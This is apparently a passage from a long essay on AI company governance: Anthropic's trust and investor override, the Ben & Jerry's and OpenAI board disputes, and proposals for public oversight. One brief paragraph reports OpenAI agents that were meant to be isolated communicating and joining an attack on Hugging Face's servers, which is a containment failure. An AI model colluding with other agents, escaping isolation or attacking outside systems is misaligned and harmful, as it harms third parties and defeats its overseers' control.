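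Even if every step of the argument holds, it shows only that people with no financial stake should have some power over the board, not that they should choose their own successors. For the second claim, Morley and colleagues mainly offer a comparison with hospital boards. A defender could also argue by elimination. If investors chose the trustees, the financial interest would return, and if managers chose them, the managers would be picking their own overseers. Managers do have some input at Anthropic, where the trustees must consult the chief executive and the directors about appointments. The argument by elimination also doesn't rule out appointment by a public authority, which is discussed in a later section.

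### What gives trustees a reason to work hard?

A trustee with no stock has one less reason to favour profit, but that doesn't give her a reason to do the work of reading safety evaluations or to challenge executives she likes.

In the nonprofits that Fama and Jensen describe, board members were usually substantial donors who served without pay, and their continued giving gave other donors some assurance that they took the work seriously. Fama and Jensen knew of only one donor-funded nonprofit without such a board, the Roman Catholic Church. They argue that vows and training that is of little use elsewhere tie priests to the Church instead. Anthropic looked for good judgment and character in its first trustees, but its published account of the trust describes no comparable bond.

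Defenders can say that directors have reputations to protect. Fama and Jensen argue that a company's outside directors are mostly managers or decision-makers at other organizations, whose careers depend on being known as competent. Their fees are small compared with the damage they would suffer if the company's oversight failed and a takeover followed. Ben Bernanke, a Nobel laureate who led the Federal Reserve through the 2008 financial crisis, has a considerable reputation to protect.

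But trustees can earn a reputation for good oversight only if people can see it. Takeovers are public, whereas Anthropic's trustees face no takeover and do not publish their votes. A trustee who quietly prevented a disaster would get no credit, and one who publicly opposed a release that proved harmless might look foolish. Concern for reputation probably does more to make trustees avoid scandal than to make them ask awkward questions in private.

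A sense of purpose may be a stronger motive. *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise* argues that a shared purpose motivates staff, and the same would apply to a trustee who took the job because she worries about AI. Hwang and Lund also argue that freedom from stockholders makes an organisation more stable and better able to plan for the long term. They cite a study of American hospitals by Lewellen, Phillips and Sertsios (2025), in which about 0.9 percent of for-profit hospitals closed each year, compared with about 0.2 percent of nonprofit ones. These figures are evidence that nonprofits last longer, but not that their boards work harder or stay closer to the mission, since a hospital can drift far from its purpose without closing. A later section covers studies of foundation-owned companies, which also bear on the claim about stability and long-term planning.

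The trustees' one-year terms are a more direct check on idleness. According to Morley and colleagues, they ensure that peers frequently re-evaluate each trustee. Peers are well placed to do this because they can see who has read the papers and who asks useful questions. Fama and Jensen give this kind of mutual monitoring an important role in large organisations, where senior people use it to get information they would otherwise lack and to decide whom to reward and promote. The trust has nobody higher up, so the monitoring works only if trustees are willing to vote out a colleague. They could also vote out a trustee for being persistently difficult, even though that trustee may be doing the job best.

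### Where would their knowledge come from?

A hard-working trustee can still lack the knowledge to notice what a specialist would. Defenders reply first that trustees can be chosen carefully. Anthropic's board spent a year searching for the original trustees and interviewing candidates, looking for strong character and a deep understanding of AI's risks. The latest appointment, of Christopher Stubbs, suggests that independence of mind still counts. He belonged to one of the teams that found that the universe's expansion is accelerating, and Daniela Amodei praised him in Kahn's report for following the data "even when it went against the prevailing wisdom of the field".

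The original emphasis on AI may be fading, however. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the trust as a body with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The four trustees in office in late October came from global health, national security, economics and astrophysics. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". People who choose their own successors can preserve a standard for decades, but they can also let it decline, and outsiders have no vote to restore it.

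Trustees do not need to be specialists if they can get good advice. Fama and Jensen point out that a private university's trustees are mainly donors, not experts in teaching or research, and rely on reports from faculty bodies and reviews by scholars at other institutions. Anthropic's trustees have a broad right to request information and resources from the company, according to Morley and colleagues. The company may refuse a request if, for example, it needs to protect confidential customer information or the cost or effort would be clearly unreasonable. But Anthropic's own staff gather the information its trustees request, whereas a university's trustees can hear from scholars who do not work for the president.

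In 2023, Anthropic called the trust an experiment and said it was not yet ready to offer the design as an example for others, because it is rare to get something like this right the first time. It included the investor override for that reason. The majority needed for an override was to grow with the trust's power, because Anthropic expected that by then it would have more experience with the design and less need to revise it, while a mistake by the company would do more harm.

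## The case for letting investors remove the guardians

Anthropic presented its investor override as a precaution in case its experiment was flawed. Two Harvard legal scholars, Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter, consider it the most sensible part of the design. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk* (2026), they argue that people who choose their own successors can harm both a company's investors and its mission. They propose letting a large majority of investors remove such people.

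They call such people self-appointed mission guardians and describe them as "agents without principals". In the economics of companies, an agent acts for someone else, the principal, who can dismiss the agent for performing badly. Directors are ordinarily the agents of stockholders. Guardians act for humanity or a social cause, neither of which can dismiss them.

### Too little and too much

Most critics expect guardians to be weak. They think the guardians will give in to pressure for profit because the company needs money, its partners and founders have leverage, and employees who own shares want the price to rise.

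Fried and Reiter accept that this can happen, but they think guardians may also do too much. A company can tie a chief executive's bonus to profit, but it can't tie a guardian's pay to a mission such as benefiting humanity, because nobody can measure it. A guardian with poor judgment or a private cause therefore has little to restrain her, and she may end up hurting both the investors and the mission. Fried and Reiter call that outcome "double trouble" and the danger of it Ben & Jerry's risk, after the company where they think it first happened.

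The argument concerns companies whose guardians can override outside investors for a costly mission. Patagonia and Bosch have mission bodies but no outside investors, and the bodies that control Hershey and Novo Nordisk depend on the companies' profits. That leaves Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Ben & Jerry's and the Israeli licence

By 1999, shares in Ben & Jerry's, a Vermont ice cream maker with progressive politics, had lost about half their peak value. The consumer-goods company Unilever offered $43.60 a share, more than the $38 offered by a group that included the co-founder Ben Cohen. The board accepted Unilever's offer in April 2000. *Preserving Social Mission in Corporate Demergers* (van den Hoek, 2025) reports that the directors had insisted that any buyer accept an independent board to look after the social mission.

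The merger agreement divided power between Unilever and that board. Unilever appointed the chief executive and controlled finance and operations. The board had primary responsibility for the social mission and the "essential integrity" of the brand, and it could block uses of the trademark that it reasonably judged inconsistent with that integrity. Independent directors held nine of the eleven seats, chose their own successors, and could be removed only by one another. Van den Hoek points out that the agreement had no procedure for changing this structure.

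Unilever and the board kept their disputes private for two decades. The board says that in 2008 Unilever dropped a plan to close a Vermont factory after the directors objected.

A businessman, Avi Zinger, had made and sold Ben & Jerry's ice cream in Israel under licence since the late 1980s, including in territory beyond the country's 1967 borders. Around 2014 activists began pressing the company to stop sales in that territory. In July 2020 its board, chaired by Anuradha Mittal, told managers to plan an end to sales in the settlements. On 19 July 2021 the company announced that it would not renew Zinger's licence when it expired at the end of 2022.

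Israeli law forbids sellers from discriminating by location, so a licensee could hardly stop selling in the settlements and keep selling in the rest of the country. The chief executive, whom Unilever had appointed, nevertheless added a promise that the brand would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The board had not agreed to this and complained publicly.

At least six American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities, and New York's fund alone held $111 million of its stock. Zinger sued. The activist investor Nelson Peltz, whose fund had been buying Unilever shares, urged its chief executive, Alan Jope, to end the boycott. Peltz joined Unilever's board in July 2022, and Jope announced his retirement that September. Fried and Reiter estimate that Unilever initially lost almost $10 billion in market value. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a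 safety mission Wall Street can veto*, puts the loss over the following months at $20 billion to $26 billion.

In June 2022 Unilever settled with Zinger by giving him permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories under Hebrew and Arabic branding. He had previously held a licence that Ben & Jerry's could decline to renew, but now he owned the business. Fried and Reiter's case centres on this outcome, because the directors had declared sales in the West Bank incompatible with the brand and their decision led to sales that no future board can stop.

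### Who controls the Ben & Jerry's board now?

The directors sued Unilever in July 2022 and settled in December. Unilever agreed to give $5 million in two payments to human rights groups that Mittal would choose in consultation with the company. It later agreed to spend $2 million a year for at least ten years on Palestinian almonds or for the direct benefit of the farmers who grow them. Unilever then rejected Mittal's choice of groups, and an arbitrator found the refusal reasonable. In November 2024 the directors sued again, alleging broken promises and censorship. Unilever denied the claims.

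By then Unilever had decided to spin off its ice cream brands. The new owner, The Magnum Ice Cream Company, listed its shares in December 2025 and changed Ben & Jerry's bylaws at about the same time. The new bylaws limited independent directors to nine years in office, including years already served, which made Mittal and two colleagues ineligible. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct, leaving only the owner's two appointees on the board.

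On 21 August 2026 a federal judge dismissed seven of the ten claims in the Ben & Jerry's directors' lawsuit against Unilever, and part of an eighth. He held that the merger agreement gave the directors no right to sue on the company's behalf, including over the appointment and removal of directors, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026). They may still challenge the new eligibility rules.

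Five days later Ben & Jerry's named three new independent directors and signalled that it would replace its charitable foundation, which had been in a long dispute with the owners over money. In July, Magnum described itself as "firmly committed" to funding the foundation, according to *Ben & Jerry’s Foundation says operations at risk unless funding restored* (Harvey, 2026). The new directors have experience in areas such as civil rights and free speech, according to *Ben & Jerry’s adds three board members to boost social mission* (Mirza, 2026). In *Ben & Jerry’s legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga* (Wells-Spackman, 2026), Cohen said the company had added the directors improperly. A spokesperson replied that the appointments followed the merger agreement.

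In September Magnum brought claims against Mittal, alleging that she had appointed friends to the board over independent candidates and had steered about $350,000 from the foundation to a nonprofit she founded, according to Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026). Her lawyer called the filing a pressure tactic, and she is suing for defamation. If the allegation about friends is true, it is an example of what can go wrong when directors choose one another.

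### Five days at OpenAI

The directors of OpenAI's nonprofit had much more power than the Ben & Jerry's board. They controlled the whole for-profit company, although Microsoft owned 49 percent of it and had committed up to $13 billion. OpenAI had advised investors in a notice to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation", because the mission came before profit.

In November 2023 the board had six members. Sam Altman was the chief executive, Greg Brockman was the chair and Ilya Sutskever was the chief scientist. The other three did not work for the company: Helen Toner, an AI researcher at Georgetown University; Adam D'Angelo, a former Facebook executive; and Tasha McCauley, a management scientist at the research organisation RAND.

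On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman on a video call. Brockman, whom they had left off the call, resigned in protest. Microsoft had only a few minutes' warning. The directors made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive.

The board's statement accused Altman of a lack of candour that had hindered its oversight, but gave no example. Reporters later learned that the board had found out about ChatGPT's release only after it happened. They also described a quarrel over a research paper in which Toner criticised OpenAI's approach to safety and praised Anthropic.

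Investors and senior managers spent the weekend trying to bring Altman back. The company's strategy chief argued that the directors' duty could not be to let the company die, and one director answered that its destruction "could be consistent with the board's mission". On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch, and Microsoft offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and their colleagues.

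On Monday about 700 of the 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless Altman returned and the board resigned. Murati and Sutskever both signed it. Sutskever had helped dismiss Altman three days earlier and now said publicly that he regretted doing so.

On Wednesday the directors gave in. All but D'Angelo agreed to leave, and Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to board meetings. Altman got his job back immediately and his board seat in March 2024.

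Fried and Reiter count this as double trouble because the directors nearly wiped out the investors and lost their own seats, while Altman stayed. Murati and Sutskever, whom reporters had described as especially concerned with safety, eventually left to start competing companies. Fried and Reiter think OpenAI may well have become less safe as a result.

### How an override is meant to work

An investor override can restrain guardians even if investors never use it. Suppose Anthropic's trustees wanted the company to drop a profitable product for a political cause that most stockholders thought had nothing to do with AI. If a large enough majority of stockholders could end the trust, the trustees would risk losing all their influence by insisting, so they would probably compromise. Fried told Gioino that when investors strongly dislike a plan, "I expect the guardians will back off".

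Fried and Reiter don't expect investors to use this power recklessly. If a model really threatened humanity, most investors would want to stop it too, and the rest might fear public criticism or government intervention. An override is most likely when the guardians look unreasonable to nearly everyone.

The size of the required majority affects who can protect the trust. In early 2026 each of Anthropic's seven founders owned just under 2 percent of the company, or roughly 13 percent together. They could have blocked an override that needed 90 percent of the shares, but not one that needed 80 percent. Anthropic had not disclosed the required majority when Fried and Reiter wrote.

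OpenAI's investors have a much weaker power. Holders of two-thirds of the votes not held by the OpenAI Foundation can remove up to a third of the company's directors in any twelve months. Fried and Reiter think this power achieves little because the Foundation can immediately fill the empty seats with its own choices. They call OpenAI's guardians "fully insulated" and Anthropic's "partly insulated".

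### When safety is expensive

The override does little harm when a danger is obvious to everyone, but trustees matter more when the evidence is disputed. Suppose Anthropic's safety researchers think there is a 2 percent chance that a new model can evade its safeguards. Managers think the researchers are wrong, and a six-month delay would cost $30 billion in sales. Many investors would sincerely believe the managers. Trustees who insisted on the delay would look unreasonable to the people who could remove them, whether or not the trustees were right.

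Trustees who foresee that reaction may never ask for the delay. There would then be no vote or public quarrel, so outsiders would find it hard to tell whether an unused override meant that the trustees were sensible or timid.

The threat of removal also pushes trustees only toward approval, because investors have a reason to remove trustees who cost them money but not trustees who approve everything. Fried and Reiter acknowledge that an override makes it more likely that guardians will do too little, and they advise regulators not to count on most companies to install strong guardians voluntarily. They add that guardians at one or two companies would do little good if competitors rushed to build whatever those companies gave up.

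Whether an investor override is worthwhile depends on whether it is worse for guardians to do too much or too little. At an ice cream company, guardians who do too much can cost investors billions, while guardians who do too little deprive the world of some good campaigns, so an override seems to do little harm. At an AI company, guardians who do too little could harm everyone. Fried and Reiter write mainly about the risk to investors, and they say they do not know whether OpenAI's fully insulated guardians are good for society.

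### Two failures out of three

Fried and Reiter compare three companies. Two had no real override and each had a crisis, while Anthropic had an override and no crisis. This is thin evidence for the override. Directors appointed by Anthropic's trust became a majority of its board only in April 2026, the month before the paper appeared, so the override had barely been tested against a trust with that much power. Fried and Reiter say they do not know why Anthropic has avoided a crisis, but mention the company's youth and the particular people in charge as possible reasons.

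The harm to Unilever's investors is also hard to measure. Unilever released disappointing financial results around the time of the boycott announcement, and rising commodity prices were hurting its profit margins. The Reuters headline that Fried and Reiter cite for Jope's retirement mentions a "debacle" over the drug company GSK and the arrival of an activist investor, but it does not mention ice cream.

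The Ben & Jerry's directors may not have defeated their own purpose. Fried and Reiter suggest in a footnote that the directors may have cared more about taking a stand than about succeeding. If so, they got part of what they wanted. They also won a promise of at least $20 million over ten years for Palestinian almond farmers, although they later accused Unilever of failing to pay.

Van den Hoek draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same company, concluding that control of the board seats protected the social mission far better than contractual promises did. She wrote in spring 2025, before Magnum changed the bylaws and the independent directors lost those seats within weeks. That loss weakens her conclusion, but it also makes it harder to describe the directors as fully insulated. Fried and Reiter reply that the legality of Magnum's move is in dispute, and that for more than four years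 everyone, including Unilever, behaved as though the owner could not remove the directors.

Poor preparation explains much of why the OpenAI board's firing of Altman failed. The directors gave the public no example of the conduct they objected to, surprised their largest investor, and chose an interim chief executive who turned against them within days. A better-prepared board might have kept enough staff on its side to survive. An investor override would not have made the directors better prepared.

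Many employees also had money at stake because they owned a share of the company's future profits. Fried and Reiter cite a *Harvard Law Review* note that calls such employees "superstakeholders", who will care more about profit than about the mission. The letter doesn't show how many people signed for financial reasons and how many signed out of loyalty to Altman or because they thought the board was wrong.

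A more natural reading of the episode is that the guardians were too weak.

OpenAI's directors had complete legal control of the company but lost it in five days, because Microsoft, its largest investor, could hire the staff and the staff were willing to go. In practice, Microsoft and the employees could already override the board. On this reading, the directors needed more support from outside the company, perhaps from a regulator, and making them easier to remove would not have helped.

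Fried and Reiter doubt that either crisis would have happened under directors who answered to people with money at risk. They are probably right, since directors elected by Microsoft would hardly have dismissed Altman without asking Microsoft. But those directors would also have been unlikely to dismiss him if he had deserved it and Microsoft had wanted to keep him.

Fried and Reiter do not claim that guardians always harm investors or the mission, and they accept that such arrangements can work for decades. They doubt that OpenAI's current directors will provoke another crisis soon, partly because competitors have caught up and engineers could again threaten to leave. They also admit that motives are hard to know. OpenAI's directors may simply have disliked Altman, and the Ben & Jerry's directors may have been pursuing personal politics.

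Fried also gave expert evidence in a private arbitration linked to one of these disputes, which he discloses in the paper without naming the dispute or the side that hired him. The paper's account of contested facts, such as whether the boycott fell within the board's historical mission, therefore calls for some care, but its argument about incentives can be judged on its merits.

### If the founders hold the override

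Fried and Reiter wrote about an override that investors held. If Mowshowitz has read Anthropic's filing correctly, the founders and employees now hold it jointly.

Founders may accept lower profits than a pension fund would, and Fried and Reiter noted that founders willing to sacrifice returns could make an investor override harder to use. Sometimes this would help the mission. If the trustees wanted to delay a model that Dario Amodei also thought dangerous, impatient investors could do little to stop them.

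Trustees who disagreed with Amodei would be in a much weaker position. Their most serious power is to elect directors who could dismiss him, but he, his co-founders and his staff might then be able to vote to overrule the trust. A vote would damage the business less than the threatened walkout at OpenAI did, and Fried and Reiter would count that as an improvement. But a vote would also make it easier for a chief executive to survive a justified dismissal.

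Outside investors could not start an override without the founders, so they would lose the protection that Fried and Reiter recommend to them. They could still hope that the founders, as large stockholders, would act against trustees who were destroying the company's value. But that shared interest will weaken as the founders give away most of their stock and keep their votes.

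## The case for making boards answer to the public

Fried and Reiter want guardians to answer to people with money at risk. Other critics think that neither investors nor the guardians' own consciences can stand in for the public. Some argue that no arrangement inside a company will withstand enough financial pressure. Others argue that people whom AI could harm should have some say over a body that claims to act for them, even if it behaves well.

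### How money gets around the structure

In *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (2023), the Harvard law professor Roberto Tallarita concluded from Sam Altman's return to OpenAI that company structures cannot contain the risks of AI. Microsoft had no vote on OpenAI's board, but it could hire Altman and his staff. Tallarita compared hiring them to buying OpenAI without paying its shareholders, according to Matteo Gatti's review of the article for Jotwell.

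Closing that gap might have made it harder for OpenAI to raise money. Tallarita expects that a company that really ruled out chasing profit would raise much less than rivals that left the question vague. Anthropic seems to be a counterexample, since it raised enormous sums while a trust gained control of its board. But its investors may have invested because they expected the trust not to interfere with profits, in which case Anthropic's fundraising would be consistent with his prediction.

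Tallarita also doubts that a board could stop a dangerous system in time. Contracts cannot cover every situation, so companies give someone, usually the board, the right to decide whatever the rules leave open. That right is useless once an AI system has stopped obeying anyone. He therefore favors government controls "of the kind used to regulate nuclear proliferation or biohazard", with good company governance as a stopgap. A regulator could not switch off an uncontrollable system either, so this argument supports government control over earlier steps, such as training and release.

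The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales had already described how listed companies lose their principles, which they call amoral drift. For example, a chemical company may pay to keep a river clean. A bidder who plans to pollute the river then offers shareholders a higher price for their shares. A shareholder with 100 shares may dislike the plan, but her decision will almost certainly not change the outcome, so she feels little responsibility and sells. Directors who foresee this pollute the river themselves to keep the bidder away.

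*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 *Harvard Law Review* chapter, traces the danger at AI companies to staff and suppliers who are paid partly in shares. OpenAI and Anthropic limited their shareholders' power but still paid staff and suppliers this way. Employees on a salary usually prefer caution, because a failed gamble could cost them their jobs. But an engineer who earns $400,000 a year and holds $5 million in shares would lose $1 million, or two and a half years' pay, if a delayed release cut the share price by a fifth. She can also find another job within days, so she has less to fear from the company's collapse than most workers would.

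Staff and suppliers can also stop a company from working, which ordinary shareholders cannot. Altman told an interviewer that OpenAI would be effectively paralysed if Microsoft cut off its servers. OpenAI's valuation rose from $29 billion to $80 billion between two sales of employees' shares, the second in February 2024. While the board was trying to replace Altman, investors were pulling out of employee share sales and considering whether to value the company's shares at zero. The chapter only speculates about the employees' motives, but the employees clearly had a lot to lose.

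One remedy in the chapter is to pay staff more shares if the company meets safety goals. A board that had already drifted from the company's mission could manipulate the safety measurements, so the chapter suggests an outside referee such as Anthropic's trust. The shares would also typically pay out after three years, while some dangers may take much longer to appear. Another remedy is cheap debt that converts to stock if the company abandons its mission, diluting other shareholders, but few investors want to lend on those terms. The chapter ends by advising citizens who think AI is dangerous not to leave the problem to private arrangements.

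Its more specific criticism of Anthropic's trust concerns who can sue the trustees. The company and its larger stockholders can. Stockholders might sue trustees for losing them money, but probably not for allowing the release of a profitable and unsafe model.

### Is the mixture itself the problem?

The Israeli law professors Levine-Schnur and Ofir (2025), in *GenAI Models and the Hybrid Governance Trap*, argue that because OpenAI combines a charity and a business, its charity lacks the open governance and independent board that hold a traditional charity accountable, and its company escapes the takeover threats and clear duties to investors that discipline an ordinary business. They call this "dual incoherence" in their summary for the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Why the Organizational Form of Corporations Matters for AI Governance* (2026). They cite a November 2017 diary entry in which Greg Brockman,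 an OpenAI co-founder, did not want to say that he and his colleagues were committed to the nonprofit form, writing that if they switched three months later, "then it was a lie".

The 2025 agreements with the attorneys general weaken part of this case, because they give a committee of the charity's board the power to halt a release. Levine-Schnur and Ofir's argument about independence is stronger. In May 2026 the two boards differed by one person, and Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor at Tufts University, asked "how can the board oversee itself?" in Tufts Now's *Elon Musk Lost, but Did the Public Interest Lose Too?* (2026). Paul Christiano's appointment to the Foundation's board in September has slightly improved its independence.

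The campaigners at Not For Private Gain (2026) see warning signs that the OpenAI Foundation is not overseeing the company independently. They cite an incident OpenAI disclosed in July, in which its models broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate, and around 700 joined the attack. The incident is evidence that OpenAI's containment failed, but it would count against the Foundation only if its directors knew or should have known of the weakness and did nothing.

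### Which doubts about Anthropic's trust have the filings settled?

In his 2024 criticism of Anthropic's trust for AI Lab Watch, Zach Stein-Perlman complained mainly about secrecy. He wanted to see the trust agreement and to know how large a majority of stockholders could change it, who held the voting shares and whether the trust was electing directors on schedule. He suspected that Anthropic kept quiet because the details would look bad.

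The 2026 filings made the agreement public and settled who holds the votes and how many directors the trust can elect.

They only partly settled his main doubt, whether the trust could do anything that stockholders disliked. The threat of an override may have passed from outside investors to the founders and employees, and no one can tell from documents whether the trustees would defy them.

Stein-Perlman accepted that some other group might need power over the trust, in case it collapsed or did something illegitimate, so he did not want the trust to be as strong as possible. He did not say which group should have that power, a question that proponents of the democratic argument try to answer.

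### Should outsiders have a vote?

Brakman Reiser explains how a charity can stray from its mission even if nobody steals from it. At first the founders sit on the board and pursue the purpose they intended, so nobody needs to monitor them. As the charity grows, more people depend on it, and the directors become only a few of those who care about it. The directors also help define the mission, so they may struggle to distinguish it from whatever they are doing.

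OpenAI's mission statement is a possible example. A scholar of nonprofit accountability reports in The Fletcher School's *Does AI Serve Society or Shareholders?* that OpenAI dropped the word "safely" from the statement in its tax filing for 2024. Outsiders had no vote on the change, though it may have little practical effect because later agreements with the attorneys general require directors to put the mission first on safety questions.

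Voting members might have noticed and objected. They join because they care about the mission, and they are less likely than directors to be drawn into the compromises of running the organization. But Brakman Reiser concludes that members monitor boards poorly. Each member knows that one vote will rarely change the result, so most do not take the time to read the accounts. They also depend on the directors for much of their information.

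A vote of the general public would have the same problem on a much larger scale. Few people would study the safety records of candidates for OpenAI's board, so elections might well reward fame. Electing a neighbourhood association's board can give people the civic practice that Brakman Reiser values in voting members, but ticking a box once a year for an AI company's directors would teach them very little.

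The remaining argument is that fairness requires giving people who must bear a risk some say in how much of it to accept. *Co-Governance and the Future of AI Regulation* (2025), from the same *Harvard Law Review* series as the chapter on drift, starts from the fact that AI will affect everyone and doubts that ordinary top-down regulation suits such a technology. The fairness argument does not depend on the public choosing better directors, but it does require deciding who counts as the public. OpenAI's mission refers to all of humanity, and an American election would exclude most people.

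### Who should be able to sue?

People who don't choose a board's members can still hold it to its purpose in court. In *Reforming Nonprofit Corporation Law*, Hansmann (1981) objected to the general rule that only the attorney general could sue a nonprofit's managers for breach of duty. He wanted to extend that right to donors and customers, because he saw a gift as a kind of purchase. Someone who gives money to a cancer institute has paid for cancer research and has a grievance if the institute takes up parapsychology.

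Hansmann thought it would be harder to get anyone to sue than to prevent the flood of nuisance suits that judges feared. A 1945 Wisconsin law let any ten donors or beneficiaries sue over a charitable trust if the attorney general refused to act, but he found no reported case in which they had used it before the state apparently replaced it in 1969. Courts could also discourage frivolous claims by making doubtful plaintiffs put up money for the other side's costs, and by requiring any award to go to the organisation.

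Hansmann was less concerned about beneficiaries than about donors, because a donor gives on the strength of an organisation's nonprofit status, while a disaster victim will take free soup from any organisation. This ranking looks wrong for an AI company, because a donor can lose only the gift, while members of the public could lose much more. His theory concerns managers who divert money, and it is much less useful when they spend the money as promised on something dangerous.

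Elon Musk, who gave OpenAI about $38 million and owns a competing AI company, sued it for breach of charitable trust and lost at trial in 2026. Few private citizens can afford such a case, so a wider right to sue could be used mostly by rivals. It would also achieve little if judges kept deferring to directors' decisions. Mead and Pollack, in *Courts, Constituencies, and the Enforcement of Fiduciary Duties in the Nonprofit Sector*, criticise earlier scholars for studying the right to sue, judicial deference and the available remedies separately.

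### What the critics would change

Some proposals would change who sits on the board. Gatti's possible reforms include letting affected groups appoint directors, perhaps with a veto over sensitive matters, and letting those groups sue on the company's behalf. People who live near data centres, workers whose jobs AI threatens and security agencies might all ask for a seat, and each would have interests besides safety. A government could fill the seats instead, as Congress fills some of the seats on the Smithsonian's board.

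Brakman Reiser describes a fuller scheme by the economists Avner Ben-Ner and Theresa Van Hoomissen. People would register as stakeholders in a nonprofit by endorsing its mission and showing that they had given it money or time. They could elect and recall the board, sue its members and receive an annual report. If too few people took part, a new state office would vote in their place. Stakeholders would have votes in proportion to their contributions, which might suit a food bank but at an AI company would give power back to the largest funders.

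Other reforms would make the board's conduct visible without changing how its seats are filled. Hansmann wanted nonprofits to publish regular reports and write narrower statements of purpose, so that outsiders could tell when directors had strayed. A more precise purpose than "benefit all of humanity" would be easier to enforce, but it could go out of date within a year or two because AI changes so quickly. Stein-Perlman suggested that Anthropic could at least let an auditor read the trust agreement and publish an opinion. Now that the agreement is public, an auditor would be more useful for checking how the trustees use their powers.

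The most ambitious proposals would have someone outside the company decide whether to release a model, or at least inspect it. Anthropic chose not to release its model Claude Mythos Preview widely after finding that it could identify and exploit unknown security flaws. The company's own judgement worked in this case, but Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* points out that no regulator had the authority to require that restraint, and no government could have stopped the company from releasing the model widely.

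The same worry lies behind a November 2026 statement, organised by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). Because the commitments were unilateral, Anthropic could withdraw them without anyone else's agreement.

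A discussion draft in Congress, the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). The liability rule would make companies answer directly to people they harm, which neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's structure does. It works best for harms a company can afford to pay for, but the damage from a catastrophe could exceed everything the company owns.

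Levine-Schnur and Ofir want lawmakers to either make nonprofit missions truly enforceable or accept that for-profit companies will dominate and regulate them through competition law, transparency rules and safety mandates. As an example of an alternative, they point to Apertus, an open language model that two Swiss universities built with the national supercomputing centre. But they acknowledge that nonprofits struggle to raise capital, and Apertus is not evidence that a public institution could pay for the most advanced systems.

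### Would public control be any better?

Politicians who can appoint directors can also misuse that power. Brakman Reiser raises this danger even for attorneys general. An attorney general who wanted to preserve a historic neighbourhood, for instance, might accuse a pro-development business group of straying from its mission just to weaken it. The temptation would be greater with an AI company. A president who controlled the board of a company with a billion users could press it to favour the government's version of events or hand over users' conversations.

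Defenders of public control can reply that the risk of abuse depends on the form that control takes. A regulator that may only block an unsafe release has less power to abuse than a politician who appoints the whole board, and fixed terms or appointments split between parties would limit any one government's influence. Companies can capture governments too. Strine (2025), writing on corporate uses of AI, stresses that outside regulation remains important and warns against letting corporations undermine it. The next section examines the evidence on how boards perform when politicians appoint them.

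Speed is a more practical difficulty. AI companies release new models every few weeks, while most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. But officials could set the tests in advance and have on-site evaluators apply them, rather than vote on every model. A building inspector likewise applies a code without asking the city council about each house. The tests would still need frequent updating, and a slow agency might leave an obsolete test in force.

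Public appointees may also know little about AI. That is a fair objection to electing board members or handing out seats as political rewards, but it is a weaker argument for boards that choose their own members, since Anthropic's trust has lost AI specialists too. A public body could at least require expertise by law.

Finally, companies might avoid such rules by choosing another legal form or moving elsewhere. Brakman Reiser expects that if states forced every nonprofit corporation to have voting members, lawyers would steer new organisations towards trusts or for-profit companies. Staff and investors can move too, and *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* expects those who dismiss the warnings about AI to prefer less scrupulous companies. This is a strong objection to any rule that binds one company or one legal form. It is weaker against a rule that covers every developer selling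 in a large market, because a company that moved its headquarters would still have to comply to sell to American or European customers. The European Union's AI Act already applies to foreign companies in this way, though Gatti is unsure whether it will encourage other governments to cooperate or antagonise them.

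## Does it matter who fills the seats?

Anthropic, its critics and the advocates of public control all assume that who chooses a board affects what the board does. Researchers have looked for this effect among charities, foundation-owned companies and ordinary listed companies, but they have rarely compared self-perpetuating boards directly with other kinds. They mostly measure profit or how busy a board is, and neither is a good guide to whether an organisation has kept to its mission. Some of the better evidence on politically appointed boards comes from European savings banks, which a later section covers with the research on financial experts.

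### Charities that recruit their friends

When a self-perpetuating board needs new members, its directors naturally think of people they know. Nonprofit Quarterly calls this the most common approach. Ostrower surveyed charities nationally about the qualities they looked for when recruiting directors. Charities that stressed friendship with a current director had less active boards in every role she asked about except fundraising, where it made no difference.

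The link with friendship remained after Ostrower's analysis accounted for the difficulty of recruiting directors, along with each charity's size, field and funding. Difficulty might otherwise have explained the link, since a charity that can't find anyone else may fall back on friends. Seventy percent of the charities found recruiting difficult, and greater difficulty was associated with less activity in every role.

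The survey did not directly compare appointment methods, but it found that boards with at least one director elected by the charity's members were more active in overseeing finances, planning, monitoring programmes and setting policy. This is modest evidence against fully self-perpetuating boards. Elections may make directors work harder, or charities with enthusiastic members may have more enthusiastic people to elect. Only 41 percent of the charities replied, and the ratings came from their own chief executives. About two-thirds of the charities spent less than $500,000 a year, so most of these boards oversaw organisations far smaller than OpenAI.

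Ostrower also found that boards on which the chief executive had a vote were less active in overseeing finances and setting policy. That counts against the OpenAI Foundation, where Sam Altman has a seat. Term limits, an obvious remedy for an entrenched board, made little difference, except that boards with them evaluated the chief executive more actively.

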